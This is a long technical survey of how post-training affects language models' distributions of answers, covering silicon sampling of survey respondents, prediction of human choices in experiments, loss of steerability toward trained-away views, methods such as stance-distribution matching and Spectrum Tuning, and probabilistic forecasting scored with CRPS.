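Training can also reward a group of answers for containing at least one success, so that a rare correct answer gets more reward than another copy of a common one. Kruszewski and colleagues tested this approach, called pass@k training, on their Lean model. Pass@256 rose from 86.5% to 87.5%, and pass@1 from 55.3% to 55.9%. In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, one version produced valid solutions to 62.7% of the image problems, compared with 55.7% for GRPO, but its quality score was 34.8%, below GRPO's 38.4%.

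Multi-answer reinforcement learning applies the same idea within a single response. The model writes several answers, and the reward depends on the whole list. Take the earlier example, where A is right 70% of the time and B 30%. If the model may give two answers and earns a point when either is right, listing both scores 1, while repeating A scores 0.7 on average. This reward encourages the model to keep B, but listing both scores 1 whether the true split is 70/30 or 50/50. Preserving the odds as well would still require a proper scoring rule.

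## Simulating survey respondents and experimental subjects

Social scientists who use a language model in place of survey respondents need it to preserve the odds between answers. The practice of simulating respondents, known as silicon sampling, usually works as follows:

1. Write a short description of a person, called a persona, with details such as age, education and political party. Take the mix of personas from a real survey of the population.
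2. Give the model one persona and one survey question, and record its answer.
3. Repeat this for many personas and treat the pooled answers as a sample of the population.

The method relies on a basic rule of probability:

P(answer) = Σ P(answer | persona) × P(persona)

The researcher chooses a mix of personas and pools the model's answers across all of them. Pooling gives the right result only if each answer is a random draw from the model's distribution of answers for that persona. People who fit the same description disagree with each other, so the model's answers for a single persona should vary too.

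Suppose a population consists of two groups of equal size, A and B, and the model always gives each persona the most common answer in its group.

| Real support in A | Real support in B | Real total | Simulated total | Real gap | Simulated gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 50% | 50% | 20 points | 100 points |
| 90% | 60% | 75% | 100% | 30 points | 0 points |

In the 60/40 case, the simulated total is exactly right, but a mild disagreement becomes a complete split. In the 90/60 case, the opponents and the difference between the groups both disappear. A total that matches a real poll is therefore weak evidence that the rest of the simulation is right.

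### The first simulated samples

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) introduced silicon sampling in *Out of One, Many*, using davinci, the base version of GPT-3. They wrote a first-person backstory for each respondent in the American National Election Studies, a major US survey, and ended it with words such as "In 2016, I voted for". They compared the model's probabilities for the two main candidates' names. The average probability of a vote for Mitt Romney in 2012 was 39.1%, compared with 40.4% among the respondents. For Donald Trump, it was 43.2% against 47.7% in 2016, and 47.2% against 41.2% in 2020.

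When the researchers took the more likely candidate as each persona's vote, that vote matched the real respondent's 85% to 89% of the time. But the backstories included party and ideology, which make most votes easy to predict. The votes matched for 97% of strong partisans but only 53% to 62% of independents, where guessing would get about 50%. Argyle and colleagues claimed only that the method could reproduce the answers of groups, not those of individuals.

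Most later work used post-trained models, which are easier to prompt. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared nine models with the US public on 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center polls. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF, typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option. Its answers gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%, which the researchers describe as close to a caricature of liberal opinion. Telling models which group to imitate helped only modestly.

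The effect of feedback training differed between models in that study. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, text-davinci-003 scored 0.71 against the opinions of political moderates, compared with 0.79 for davinci. A feedback-tuned model from the company AI21 scored 0.80, and the company's similarly named base model scored 0.81. The companies disclosed too little about their training to explain the difference.

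### Pooling personas or asking for the distribution

Jang and colleagues tested the central assumption by giving GPT-4o the same persona and question repeatedly. They paired each of 20 opinion questions, answered on a five-point scale, with five personas and ran each pair 50 times. In 57 of the 100 pairs, all 50 answers were the same, and in 80 pairs, one answer made up more than 90% of responses. GPT-4o's failure to produce random numbers therefore extends to opinions, where the prompt doesn't specify a distribution.

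In the main experiment, 100 personas answered 100 questions once each. The pooled answers had an average total variation distance of 0.46 from Pew's results. With 100 answers per question, a perfect sampler would have a distance of about 0.08 by chance. The researchers then replaced the personas with descriptions of people who had actually answered each question. The distance was 0.48, so a poor choice of personas doesn't explain the error.

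Asking GPT-4o once, without personas, to write out the public's distribution of answers reduced the distance to 0.22. This also beat pooling on three small open models. Even on the 25 questions where GPT-4o's descriptions were worst, their average distance was 0.34, compared with 0.49 for pooling.

Pew publishes its results, so some of this accuracy may come from polls in the training text. If so, descriptions would be less accurate for a new question or a population that pollsters rarely study. Jang and colleagues accept that a researcher can't verify a description in advance without human data to compare it with.

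Agreement between models can't replace that data, because the models don't agree. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked nine open models to write distributions over 300 airports that a traveller might fly to. Each model gave fairly stable answers when asked repeatedly, but different models gave very different distributions, so a stable answer isn't necessarily an accurate one. Models disagreed even within the Llama family, where switching sizes changed the distribution more than changing prompt details did. Choosing among 300 airports is harder than choosing among five survey options, so the disagreement may be smaller in ordinary polls.

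Some simulations, such as those in which simulated people talk to one another, need an answer from each persona. For these, Jang and colleagues randomly varied the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt. This reduced GPT-4o's pooled error by 21%, from 0.46 to 0.36, without extra calls to the model. Changing only spaces, punctuation and opening words had almost no effect.

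Almost any added variety would bring such repetitive answers closer to a real poll, so the researchers also compared Democratic and Republican personas. The correlation between the simulated and real partisan gaps rose from 0.57 to 0.68 on the 25 questions with enough data, which suggests that the new variation wasn't just noise. But the variation comes from the model's sensitivity to wording, not from differences between people who fit the same persona. The method also isn't reliable for every format, and on eight two-option questions it raised the error of Qwen2.5 7B from 0.15 to 0.22.

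### Too little variation between people

GPT-5.4 has the same problem as GPT-4o. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) used GPT-5.4 to simulate 2,012 Singaporean respondents to the World Values Survey, generating 30 versions of each. They used eight questions about immigration and 19 about whether behaviours are ever justifiable. The average answers were moderately accurate, but opinions varied too little.

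The simulated respondents also combined opinions in ways that real people don't, which can happen even when a simulation gets every average right. The researchers drew a map of the human answers in which two answers are close together if the same people tend to give both. They mapped the simulated answers the same way and found little similarity when they compared the two maps.

Lam and colleagues also compared asking questions in separate calls with asking for all of a persona's answers in one call. The single call was at least as accurate and cost about $300 instead of $600 for the whole experiment, but it had the same basic weaknesses, so its samples still aren't trustworthy.

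Factors other than post-training could also explain the narrow spread. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) compared language models with a random forest, a statistical method that combines many decision trees. The language models' answers had 67% to 85% of the variance of the human answers, and the random forest's had 72%. Any method that predicts people's answers from a few facts about them tends to give predictions that are closer to the average than the real answers are. In the 90/60 example, predicting each person's group average would keep only 12% of the variance in individual answers.

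This is a good objection to blaming post-training for all of the narrowing. It doesn't justify pooling, because a model that drew correctly from each persona's distribution would reproduce the full variance. The same paper tested models edited to weaken their safety training. The variance rose from 85% to 90% of the human level for gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, but fell from 67% to 45% for Google's Gemma 3, so safety training doesn't have a consistent effect on variety.

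Lost variety matters especially when researchers want to study a demographic group. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024) argues that models misrepresent groups and flatten them, portraying their members as more alike than they are. It reports both problems in four models, based on studies with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. It also warns that prompting a model with an identity can imply that the identity determines what a person thinks.

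A larger test supports the concern about groups. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 datasets of opinions, judgements and choices, and scored models on a scale where 100 means a perfect match to the human distribution and 0 means no better than giving every option equal probability. The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. When the prompt specified a group instead of the whole population, average scores fell by 1.2 points for groups defined by gender, 5.0 for political groups and 9.9 for groups defined by religious practice. The researchers chose questions on which groups differed strongly, so the usual drop is probably smaller.

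### Predicting choices in experiments

Psychologists want to predict what people do as well as what they say they think in surveys. For *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from behavioural experiments with 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses. In one experiment, people pressed one key if a string of letters such as "seaplane" was an English word and another if it wasn't.

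The researchers gave each model the transcript up to a response and recorded the probability it assigned to what the person actually did. They averaged the log loss over all the responses. This avoids the problem of repeated sampling because the model never produces an answer.

Post-trained models did worse than their base models in almost every comparison across the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. The gap, measured by Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the values), averaged 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to handle images.

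These effects are small. If the losses followed a bell curve, a d of 0.11 would mean that a randomly chosen loss from the tuned model would be higher than one from the base model about 53% of the time, versus 50% if there were no difference. The result is a good reason to prefer the base model when both are available. Tuned models may still be useful for predicting people, since the variation within each experiment is much larger than the difference between versions.

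The gap has grown across generations of Qwen, though it remains small.

| Generation | Gap between base and instruction-tuned models (d) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

The base models improved over the same period, so the gap could have widened even if newer tuned models predict people no worse than older ones did.

### Why overconfidence is only part of the explanation

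Tuned models might do worse on log loss only because they are overconfident. If so, post-training would not change accuracy, the share of responses that match the model's top choice, because a model that moves from 70/30 to 99/1 keeps the same top choice.

Binz and colleagues checked accuracy on experiments with a fixed set of choices and found that it fell as well. Post-training had therefore changed which response the models gave the highest probability, at least in some cases, and raising the temperature can't reverse that. The check doesn't show how much of the gap comes from overconfidence and how much from different predictions. Fitting a temperature to each tuned model and measuring the remaining gap would help to separate the two.

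The prompt format doesn't explain the gap either. The main results used plain transcripts, which look more like a base model's training text than a chat does. But the instruction-tuned models did even worse when the transcripts were in the models' own chat formats.

The gap was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. The researchers suggest that reasoning training replaces human shortcuts and mistakes with correct answers. This is plausible and would also explain why accuracy fell, because a model that solves a puzzle correctly is bad at predicting the answers of people who usually get it wrong.

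### When post-training helps

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) found a more mixed pattern in economic games. It compared 120 pairs of base and tuned models on 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games, such as bargaining and the prisoner's dilemma. The base model's predictions correlated better with people's decisions in 213 of 235 valid comparisons, and its advantage remained when both models received the same prompt.

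The result reversed for simpler decisions. Tuned models outperformed base models about four times as often as the reverse on games played only once, and about twice as often on choices between lotteries. They also did better in the first round of the longer games. Shapira and colleagues argue that post-training teaches models how people ought to behave. This helps when people roughly follow the textbook solution but hurts once they start to retaliate or return favours.

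This seems to conflict with Psych-201, where post-training made models worse in every area, including economic games and risky choices. The scoring may explain part of the difference. Correlation is high if a model correctly predicts which choices will be more popular, even when its probabilities are too extreme, so the same predictions could score better than an untuned model's on correlation and worse on log loss. The studies also used different experiments, so this explanation needs a direct test.

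Whether tuning helps also depends on how much people disagree. Hu and colleagues compared 13 pairs of models, reading token probabilities from the base models and asking the tuned models to write out a distribution. Tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where most people agreed. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew, and tuning lowered the score once the entropy of the human answers passed about 80% of its maximum, which for a question with two options is a split of about 76/24. A tuned model is therefore probably the better choice when people split 90/10, and the base model when they split 55/45.

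The researchers estimated that tuning added 6.5 points by improving general performance, probably because the models followed instructions better, and subtracted 1.7 points by reducing entropy. The net effect in that analysis was positive. But the tuned models had the advantage of describing a distribution instead of sampling from it, so the result doesn't show that pooling their answers works.

More reasoning made little difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 40.8 to 39.5 when it reasoned before answering, while the score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 27.8 to 29.0 with more reasoning effort. Much of the difficulty may be in knowing what people do, and a model can't gain that knowledge by reasoning for longer.

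### Personas and training on human data

Personas don't improve predictions of individuals' behaviour, even with a base model. Binz and colleagues added details about each participant to the transcripts, including age, gender, nationality, education and any clinical diagnosis. The effect on prediction was negligible for both base and tuned models (d = −0.02 to 0.02), even in experiments on how behaviour changes with age, where knowing a participant's age should have helped.

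This doesn't contradict the early voting results, because party membership predicts how someone will vote much better than age and nationality predict which key they will press. The transcripts also contained each person's earlier responses, which probably gave the model more information than a list of personal details could. The test does show that adding a biography doesn't make a model simulate a particular person.

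Training on human data has worked better. *Centaur* (2024) describes a Llama model with 70 billion parameters fine-tuned on Psych-101, the predecessor of Psych-201. The developers trained low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, on about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. Because these were real choices, the model also learned from people's mistakes.

Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on tasks from Psych-201 that were not in its training data. Centaur predicted people better than its base model did, with an average d of 0.28 and a standard error of 0.10, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.48. Even so, this is strong evidence that post-training doesn't have to make models less like people; its effect depends on what the training rewards.

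Centaur's advantage is smaller on some other tasks. On *SimBench*, it scored 8.5, compared with 16.6 for the ordinary instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model, and both beat the base model. Hu and colleagues report that instruction tuning helped most where people agreed, while Centaur was better at preserving disagreement. No model in their study had both strengths.

A separate objection is that Centaur predicts behaviour without explaining it. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that the model proposes no mechanism of thought and could probably fit any data with regular patterns. This matters to a psychologist who wants a theory of the mind, but much less to someone who only wants to know how people will respond to a new experiment, provided that the predictions hold up.

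For surveys, a more direct approach is to train models to predict how a group's answers are distributed, which ordinary preference training doesn't do. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, collected 3,362 questions and about 70,000 examples of how particular groups had answered. Fine-tuning on this data reduced the gap between models and people by up to 46%, though most of the original gap often remains. The improvement carried over to surveys and groups outside the training data.

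### What a simulated sample can support

A simulated sample is most useful before a real study. Argyle and colleagues suggest using one to try out question wordings and decide which relationships are worth testing. Their simulation of how partisans describe each other cost $29. The results from Singapore are a reason to be careful when choosing relationships this way, because a model that links opinions incorrectly could lead researchers to test the wrong ones. That would waste some effort, but researchers could still discover the error in the real study.

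To estimate public opinion with a model, a researcher should ask it to describe the whole distribution of answers, and should check its estimates for similar questions against real answers from the same population. A good match makes the new estimate more credible, but it doesn't show that the model is right about the size of a minority within a group, how much two groups differ or which opinions go together, unless the check covered those too. A good match for a population also doesn't mean that the model can predict any one member's answers.

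A large number of simulated answers does not make them accurate. With 10,000 independent calls, the standard error of a simulated percentage is at most half a percentage point, but it measures only uncertainty about the model's average answer. If the model gives 90% support for a policy that 60% of people support, more calls will estimate the 90% more precisely without bringing it closer to 60%. A random sample of 400 people has a standard error of at most 2.5 points, and that error measures uncertainty about the population.

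## Steering a model towards views it was trained away from

Persona prompts and many ordinary requests work only if the model can give answers other than its default ones. An assistant might suggest a recipe with meat to a user it knows nothing about, but it should switch once the user mentions being vegan. Developers use post-training to change the default, but this may also damage the model's ability to switch.

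*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) gives the two effects separate names, and a model can have either one without the other. Default collapse means that a model's answers concentrate on one view when the prompt doesn't ask for a particular view. Steerability loss means that explicit instructions to take another view become less effective.

### Training towards one side

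The experiments used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers. For example, one question is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary flexible. GPT-4 wrote the questions, and research students reviewed them. The questions cover six dimensions from Geert Hofstede's work on cultural values, such as individualism versus collectivism and deference to hierarchy versus equal standing.

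For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model to choose the answers on one side and another to choose the opposite answers, which makes 12 runs. They applied SFT to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO to GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF to Llama 3.1. GPT-4.1 mini was already a finished assistant, so its results show the effect of extra training, not the effect of turning a base model into an assistant.

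At each checkpoint, the models answered new questions with no instruction, then with a strict instruction to follow one side, then with the same instruction for the other side. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed both instructions. The models also answered in their own words, and GPT-5.6 Luna rated the position they took on a seven-point scale. The table shows the averages for Llama 3.1 during SFT.

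| Measure | Before training | 48 updates | 1,314 updates | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerable multiple-choice questions | 88% | 27% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Free text, no instruction (4 = balanced, 7 = trained side) | 4.00 | 5.54 | 6.11 | 6.09 |
| Free text, told to take the opposing side (7 = opposing side) | 6.28 | 5.94 | 4.89 | 5.12 |

The default shifted quickly. All three models chose the trained side on nearly every multiple-choice question within a small fraction of the first pass through the data, and Llama ended at 100%. In free text, the first 48 updates, about a tenth of one pass, produced most of the shift in the default but only a small drop in steerability, which fell mostly after that.

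These effects also spread to new topics. The researchers left all questions about work and family out of the training data, but the final Llama models still chose the trained side on 99% of them and were steerable on about 1%.

The models lost less steerability in written arguments than in multiple-choice answers. At 1,314 updates, Llama chose the trained side under both instructions on almost every question, but when told to write for the opposing side, its text still favored that side on average. GPT-4.1 mini also stayed highly steerable in free text until the last two checkpoints. Training had taught the models to pick one of two listed answers, and they lost the most steerability on that task.

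Another complication is that the tests used the letters A and B as answers, whereas Llama had trained on whole sentences. Some trained models gave almost no probability to either letter, which makes the comparison between the letters unreliable. But in the six runs where the letters kept at least 80% of the probability, steerability was at most 0.9%, so the change of format can't explain the collapse.

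### Whether a stronger KL penalty helps

With DPO, steerability depended heavily on the penalty weight β. It stayed above 80% at β = 2 but fell below 25% at β = 0.05, although the default distribution collapsed almost completely at every setting. (The paper reports the reciprocals of β, 0.5 and 20.) A model can therefore have a very narrow default distribution and still follow instructions to take the other side.

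The RLHF results are harder to interpret. Lowering the penalty coefficient β from 0.2 to 0.001 raised the share of default answers on the trained side from 52% to 92%, and multiple-choice steerability fell faster when β was smaller. In free text, however, steerability depended on the length of training, and some runs with a stronger penalty were less steerable at the end, with a final score of 4.31 at β = 0.1 compared with 5.38 at β = 0.001.

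One likely reason is that the penalty compared only the relative probabilities of the two listed answers, so it didn't stop the model from moving probability to other text. At β = 0.1, the final models gave the two answer sentences a combined probability of only 19%, and the judge accepted only 69% of their free-text answers as valid. The strong-penalty runs may therefore show general damage to the model, and they are weak evidence about an ordinary KL penalty, which covers the whole output.

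The researchers also trained reward models on mixed preferences. When 75% of the training questions favoured one side and 25% the other, the default collapsed as completely as with unanimous labels, reaching 93% at β = 0.001. With a 55/45 split, it reached 70%. The formula for the RLHF optimum predicts this amplification of the majority. Each question had a single label, and the reward model also extended the majority's view to most of the questions labelled the other way.

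### Failing to recognise a view or declining to give it

A model might fail to follow an instruction because it can't identify which answer fits the requested view, or because it can but still gives its usual answer. To distinguish these cases, Dierking and colleagues gave the model a description of one side and asked which of the two answers matched it, specifying that the question was not about the model's own preference. They counted a question as recognised if the model chose the correct answer for both sides.

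During SFT on Llama, recognition fell from 76% to 11% while steerability fell from 88% to 0.9%. By the end, on only about 10% of questions did the model recognise both sides but not follow both, so declining to give a known answer accounts for a small part of the failure on this test. Kabir (2025), in *When Models Refuse*, raises the similar possibility that models that won't argue a political position lack the internal representations needed to argue it, although people usually take the refusal for a safety measure.

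The researchers then took the collapsed Llama models and trained them only on recognition questions, with correct answers for both sides.

| Llama 3.1, new questions | Before SFT | After SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Steerable | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Default on the trained side | 50% | 100% | 90% |

Steerability in free text also recovered to 6.63, above its starting level of 6.28. Most models kept their trained default, although in one run the default fell to 35%. Three of the 12 models gave many invalid free-text answers, and one gave valid answers only 21% of the time.

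This repair is useful, but it doesn't show that lost recognition causes lost steerability. The recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, as the paper acknowledges, so the models may have relearned to use the described principle. Before any training, Llama could be steered on more questions than it recognised, so a model doesn't need to pass the recognition test to follow an instruction. In a replication with political survey questions, SFT lowered steerability from 46% to 31% while recognition rose from 13% to 33%. A control group trained on another task that requires following a stated principle would help show whether recognition training itself restores steerability.

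The collapsed models could still write in favour of the opposing view, and a short period of training restored their multiple-choice ability, so the original training had not erased that view. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) found related evidence in Llama 3.1 8B. Tam used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to identify a direction in the post-trained model's activations that separates Republican from Democratic text. When completing 84 unfinished sentences, the base model often wrote in a partisan voice, while the post-trained model gave balanced descriptions. Adding partisan features to the activations changed what the base model wrote but had little effect on the post-trained model's text.

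Post-training seems to have weakened the link between partisan information and the model's output. Tam concludes that it cut the link, which is too strong, because earlier work had reversed the same post-trained model's stance by pushing along the whole partisan direction. Tam also studied only one model and didn't ask it to argue for a side, so the result supports the idea that the information survives but doesn't show how easily a user could reach it.

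### How far this applies to released models

Dierking and colleagues deliberately used a one-sided training signal so that they could trace the loss to a known cause. They do not present their trained models as typical of deployed ones, whose training combines many objectives and values. They trained each configuration only once.

Ordinary preference data is probably much less one-sided about values. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that SFT largely sets a model's values and that preference training on widely used datasets barely changes them, because the preferred and rejected answers express similar values. Preference training did override the values from SFT when it used synthetic pairs whose answers differed more in the values they expressed.

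Released models do show a milder loss. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. They tested whether a model could adapt to examples in the prompt, such as by predicting a person's next survey answer from that person's earlier ones. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On eight tests of general knowledge and ability, it lowered accuracy in only 2 of 24 comparisons, so tuned models hadn't lost the general ability to use examples.

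Some of the apparent loss is overconfidence. When Gemma predicted individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, tuning made it only slightly worse at picking the most likely answer but much worse at estimating how likely that answer was. Accuracy fell from 42.1% to 40.4%, while log loss rose from 1.50 to 4.10 and ECE rose from 0.015 to 0.223.

### Stance-distribution matching

Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to prevent default collapse during reward training. The developer chooses how often each view should appear, and training maximises reward while keeping the model close to that target. With λ as the weight on the target, the objective is:

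expected reward − β × KL(model, starting model) − λ × KL(views expressed, target)

The new penalty depends only on the total probability of each view. Moving probability between two answers that express the same view doesn't affect it, so reward and the ordinary KL penalty still decide which of those answers the model prefers. If ordinary RLHF would give view s a share r(s), and the target share is q(s), the optimal share is proportional to:

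r(s)^(β/(β+λ)) × q(s)^(λ/(β+λ))

Suppose two views start at 50/50, one earns 0.1 more reward, and β = 0.01. Ordinary RLHF would favour the higher-scoring view by about 22,000 to 1. With a 50/50 target and λ = 0.1, the optimum is about 71/29. Lowering β further can't push the split past 73/27, because λ still limits the effect of the reward.

In practice, the method, called stance-distribution matching, works as follows:

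1. Choose a value dimension and a target distribution over a seven-point scale between its two sides.
2. Have a language model decide which training prompts bear on that dimension. Only these prompts receive the new penalty.
3. Sample eight answers to each prompt, and have a language model place each answer on the scale.
4. Pool recent ratings across all the relevant prompts. Give extra reward to answers at points on the scale that are rarer than the target, and less to those that are too common.

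Pooling avoids the need for a large sample on every prompt, but it lets a model meet a 50/50 target by always taking one side on half the questions and the other side on the rest. The paper argues that matching the target across questions is the more natural aim, since users mostly ask a question once. That aim would not help someone who wants to hear both sides of a particular question.

The researchers tried the method in two runs on a version of Llama 3 8B. In one, they rewarded answers that favoured achievement and set a target for views on hierarchy. The share of default answers that favoured achievement rose from 43% to 97%, while the KL divergence from the hierarchy target fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the other run, the divergence fell from 1.12 to 0.67, a proportionally smaller improvement, because the reward conflicted with the target on questions that involved both dimensions.

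These results are encouraging but preliminary. The same language model judged the answers during training and in the final evaluation, so the policy may have learned some of that judge's quirks. The researchers also haven't shown that the method preserves steerability. A model that is balanced by default won't necessarily take a particular side when asked.

### Spectrum Tuning

Sorensen and colleagues address steerability more directly, by training on tasks that have a spread of valid answers. Their dataset covers more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including individuals' opinions, collections of poems and draws from random distributions. Spectrum Tuning starts from a base model and works as follows:

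1. Take a description of a task and several outputs from the same source, such as one person's answers to a survey. Include the survey questions as inputs.
2. Put the outputs in random order after the description.
3. Train with log loss on the outputs, but not on the description or inputs.
4. In 20% of cases, omit the description and exclude the first output from the loss, so that the model has to learn the task from examples.
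5. Stop after one pass through the data, before the model memorises particular answers.

The model predicts the first output from the description alone, so it does best by spreading its probability over all the answers that fit. For later outputs, it does best by adjusting to the examples so far. Ordinary SFT also uses log loss, but it usually trains on one answer per prompt and rarely rewards this kind of adjustment.

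The table shows averages over the three model families. The first three columns give the number of different valid answers in 100 attempts on 22 tasks that a program could check. The last column gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence from target distributions, mostly of human answers, on seven datasets left out of training.

| Model | Description only | Three examples | Both | Divergence from target |
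|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.8 | 37.2 | 44.2 | 0.083 |
| Instruction-tuned | 11.7 | 21.5 | 20.7 | 0.228 |
| Spectrum-tuned | 36.7 | 42.1 | 49.2 | 0.069 |

Spectrum Tuning helps most when the prompt contains a description but no examples. Given such a prompt, base models produce mostly invalid answers, and instruction-tuned models repeat a few valid ones. When the prompt includes examples, a base model is already nearly as good as a spectrum-tuned one. In tests of steerability on new tasks, Spectrum Tuning lowered the base model's log loss in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons but made no significant difference in 28 of 33 free-text ones.

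The method also worked almost as well when it started from instruction-tuned models, which reached 33.4 valid answers from a description alone and matched the divergence of 0.069. This is further evidence that much of the ability lost in ordinary post-training can be recovered.

However, spectrum-tuned models are weaker assistants. They score about as well as base models on general tests but below instruction-tuned models, and they often miss precise requirements such as answering in five words. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that a developer may need separate models for giving the best single answer and for giving a faithful spread of answers.

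### Whether a default should be narrow

There is a good case for a narrow default, because developers want a model to behave predictably when a user gives little context and want some outputs, such as help with building a bomb, to be extremely rare. A default can also be too weak. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that models can drift from their usual assistant persona during some natural conversations, even when nobody is trying to cause it.

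Dierking and colleagues accept that a narrow default can be useful, but argue that the model should depart from it once the context shows what a user needs. OpenAI states a similar policy in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which calls defaults "overridable starting points" and separates them from a smaller set of hard rules that users and developers can't override. A user can change the model's tone or point of view, but not its rules against contributing to serious physical harm.

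The reply is convincing for questions on which reasonable people differ. The DPO runs at β = 2 and the recognition training both produced models with a strong default that still took the other side when instructed, so a model can be reliable and still steerable. It is less clear whether this holds near the hard rules, because CDEval contains only harmless choices and these experiments didn't test whether recognition training or Spectrum Tuning also makes a model easier to talk into answering dangerous requests. A developer would need to measure that before using either method on a public assistant.

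## Forecasting

A narrow default can suit an assistant, but a forecaster also has to consider outcomes that probably won't happen. A single probability is enough for a yes/no question, such as whether two countries will sign a ceasefire by March. But a forecast of a quantity, such as the number of measles cases four months from now, needs a whole distribution, because a hospital has to plan for a bad season as well as a typical one. Post-trained models are now very good at yes/no questions, but post-training seems to make at least some models worse at forecasting quantities whose growth accelerates and then stops.

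### Scoring events and quantities

For yes/no questions, the Brier score (the squared error of the forecast) is enough, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends it to quantities, and lower is again better:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

Here y is the actual value, F(z) is the forecast probability that the value will be z or less, and 1[z ≥ y] is 1 if y is z or less and 0 otherwise. CRPS is therefore the Brier score for the question "Will the value be z or less?", integrated over all z. If the forecast is a single number, CRPS is the distance between that number and the actual value.

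Suppose two forecasters predict a week's cases of a disease, and the actual number is 120.

| Forecast | Chance of more than 100 cases | Brier score for that question | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% on 80, 50% on 120, 25% on 160 | 75% | 0.06 | 5 |
| 10% on 80, 50% on 120, 40% on 2,000 | 90% | 0.01 | 301 |

The second forecaster does better on the yes/no question but about 60 times worse on CRPS. Nearly all of its CRPS of 301 comes from thresholds between 120 and 2,000 cases, where the forecast gives a 40% chance of a higher number. The squared error is 0.16 at each threshold across that 1,880-case range. Scoring only the yes/no question about 100 cases would miss this mistake.

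### When fast growth stops

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found the same contrast in real models. They ranked 29 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, by an index that combines many benchmarks, then measured the rank correlation (ρ) between capability and forecasting skill. A positive ρ means more capable models forecast better.

Their main test, ForecastBench-Sim, uses a strategy game in which AI players build rival empires. The software stops each game partway and produces a long report on the state of the world. The models being tested then forecast quantities such as an empire's treasury or population. The games are new, so their results cannot be in any model's training text. Models give five quantiles, the values they estimate the outcome has a 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% chance of falling below.

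More capable models had better CRPS at the shortest of seven horizons (ρ = +0.67) but worse CRPS at the longest (ρ = −0.42, with a 95% interval from −0.72 to −0.02). On yes/no questions about the same games, more capable models did better (ρ = +0.45). The format of the questions doesn't explain the difference. The researchers took the quantile forecasts for the four quantities that often fall during a game and turned them into yes/no forecasts. On these same forecasts, more capable models had better Brier scores (ρ = +0.50) but worse CRPS (ρ = −0.51).

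To isolate the cause, they simulated 50 epidemics in which infections grow exponentially until a public health measure slows transmission. Models saw 60 days of unlabeled, rising numbers and forecast up to 210 days ahead. More capable models again did worse (ρ = −0.62). In a control where the numbers rose in a straight line before dropping, more capable models did better (ρ = +0.61). An appendix to the paper instead describes this control as showing no relationship. Under either description, more capable models didn't do worse, so a sudden drop isn't enough to cause the effect.

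Every simulated epidemic ended, so a high forecast was bound to be wrong eventually. The researchers also tested the models on 1,339 real measles seasons in US states and territories from 1928 to 1962, without selecting for severity. More capable models forecast better two weeks ahead (ρ = +0.64) but worse 16 weeks ahead (ρ = −0.42). These seasons always subsided too, but that is how measles really behaves. The reversal did not appear for influenza, which grows less explosively.

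### Why the upper end of the forecast matters

The problem is in the upper quantiles. In the strategy game, more capable models had much better 90% quantiles at the shortest horizon (ρ = +0.78) and worse ones at the longest (ρ = −0.57), while their 10% quantiles changed little. Their distributions were also wider (ρ = +0.73), unlike the narrowed distributions found in random numbers and survey answers. More capable models detect accelerating growth and raise their upper quantiles to follow it, which causes large errors when the growth stops.

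Merrill and colleagues say that this penalty comes mainly from common cases where the outcome stays near the median, but their measles results suggest that a few extreme forecasts matter more. At 16 weeks, only 21% of outcomes fell below the forecasts' 90% quantile, when 90% should have, so most forecasts were too low. The more capable models came closer to 90%. They also had better Brier scores at every threshold tested, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of actual outcomes. CRPS adds up the scores at all thresholds, so their worse CRPS probably comes mostly from thresholds above that range. Three models, including OpenAI's o4-mini, had an average CRPS of more than 100,000 cases, compared with about 400 for some of the best.

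This makes the finding narrower than the paper's title suggests. The more capable models were better at answering ordinary questions about the size of a measles season, but some gave substantial probability to absurdly large numbers. Checking a few extra thresholds, as the paper recommends, will therefore catch the problem only if some of those thresholds are far above the size of any past season.

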